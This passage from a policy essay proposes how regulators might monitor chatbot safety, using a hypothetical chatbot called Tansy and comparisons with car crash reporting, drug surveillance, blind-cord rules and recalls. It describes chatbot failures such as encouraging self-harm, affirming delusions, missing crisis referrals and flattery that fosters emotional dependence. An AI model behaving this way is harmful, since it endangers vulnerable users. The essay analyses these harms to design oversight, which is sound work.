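The 30-second window wouldn't work for chatbots. A car rarely crashes by coincidence within 30 seconds of using an automated system, but at the world's average suicide rate, about 15 of Tansy's users would die by suicide each month even if Tansy had no effect on them. The operator would never learn of most of these deaths. If it had to report every user suicide it learned of, the total would mainly reflect how many families contacted it.

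A better trigger would combine a serious outcome with something the chatbot did or failed to do. Tansy's operator might have five days to report a death, suicide attempt or psychiatric admission if the conversations showed that Tansy had encouraged self-harm, affirmed a delusion or failed to offer crisis help. It could report similar failures with no known injury in a monthly total, as companies do for less serious crashes. All operators would have to search their logs for these failures. Otherwise, a company that looked carefully would report more of them than a careless rival and appear more dangerous.

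Cruise's omission shows why a regulator also needs access to the original record. For a chatbot, that record is the conversation, which is far more private than a video of a street. A regulator could limit its requests to serious cases and get consent from the user or their family where possible.

### What operators can learn from their records

Tansy's operator knows how many people used each version, for how long, and what both sides wrote, whereas a drug maker knows roughly how many packets it has sold. The operator can therefore calculate a failure rate for every version, which neither voluntary reports of side effects nor the crash order can provide. It also doesn't have to rely on complaints. The eleven it received in a quarter would have revealed less than 1 percent of the roughly 1,350 missed referrals estimated from its tests, even if each complaint concerned a different one.

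The records still contain little about what happened to users afterwards. For medicines, the FDA's Sentinel system partly fills that gap by searching insurance and hospital data for illnesses that follow a prescription. Doing the same for chatbots would mean linking health records to people's accounts, which most users might refuse. Researchers could reduce the privacy risk by linking health records only to the chatbot version and hours of use, not to conversations, and only for people who agreed.

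Operators can also run randomised trials much more cheaply than drug makers. Tansy's operator could give each major update to a random half of a group of adult volunteers before releasing it to everyone. If the update reduced the share who saw friends every week from 60 to 57 percent, about 4,200 replies from each half would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. The operator could have caught the March fault this way, at least if the effect was that large within a few weeks. Operators should not use this method to test an update that already looks dangerous.

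### Differences between users

Manufacturers can't know whether a small child will visit a home, so the CPSC tried to remove dangerous cords from every custom blind. A chatbot operator can give teenagers a different version or respond differently to someone in crisis, so banning a feature for everyone is harder to justify than banning a cord, especially where adults value the feature.

But exceptions can leave the hazard in place. The voluntary standard for custom blinds made a safer control the default but let customers choose cords instead. If a chatbot's protections apply only to users who admit to being under 18, or only to products sold as companions, they will miss many of the people they are meant for. A regulator should therefore check how many vulnerable users receive the protection.

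### Voluntary standards, recalls and investigations

It would be a poor model for chatbots to require a regulator to defer to an industry standard until the regulator can prove that standard inadequate. Under that requirement, the CPSC took decades to act against a hazard whose cause was obvious, and its rule still failed in court. A regulator trying to show that a voluntary limit on flattery did not adequately reduce emotional dependence would have far weaker evidence. The approach to infant products is more promising. Companies could use their knowledge to draft the first standard, and a regulator could make it binding and strengthen it as evidence arrived.

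Any such regulator would have to expect a challenge to its data. Under the ruling on cords, an American agency generally can't rely on incident reports that it withholds from the public. Removing a name from a hospital report may be enough to protect a family, but a long chatbot conversation about a marriage or a workplace can identify someone without any names. Standard forms that record the chatbot version, the failure and the outcome would be easier to publish than transcripts.

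Recalls should work better for chatbots than for cars. Many owners never bring a recalled car in for repair, while an operator can replace a faulty version for everyone within about a day, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Tesla's recall suggests that the operator should also have to show, with new tests and real conversations, that the replacement has fixed the problem. The operator should keep the withdrawn version so that investigators can examine it.

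No country has an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board for chatbots. Such a body could investigate a death without defending an earlier decision to approve the product, and it could publish its findings even if the family and the company settled. Its investigators could use chat logs as crash investigators use flight recorders. It would be less useful for harms that develop slowly, so regulators would still need scheduled reports and comparisons between groups of users to detect them.
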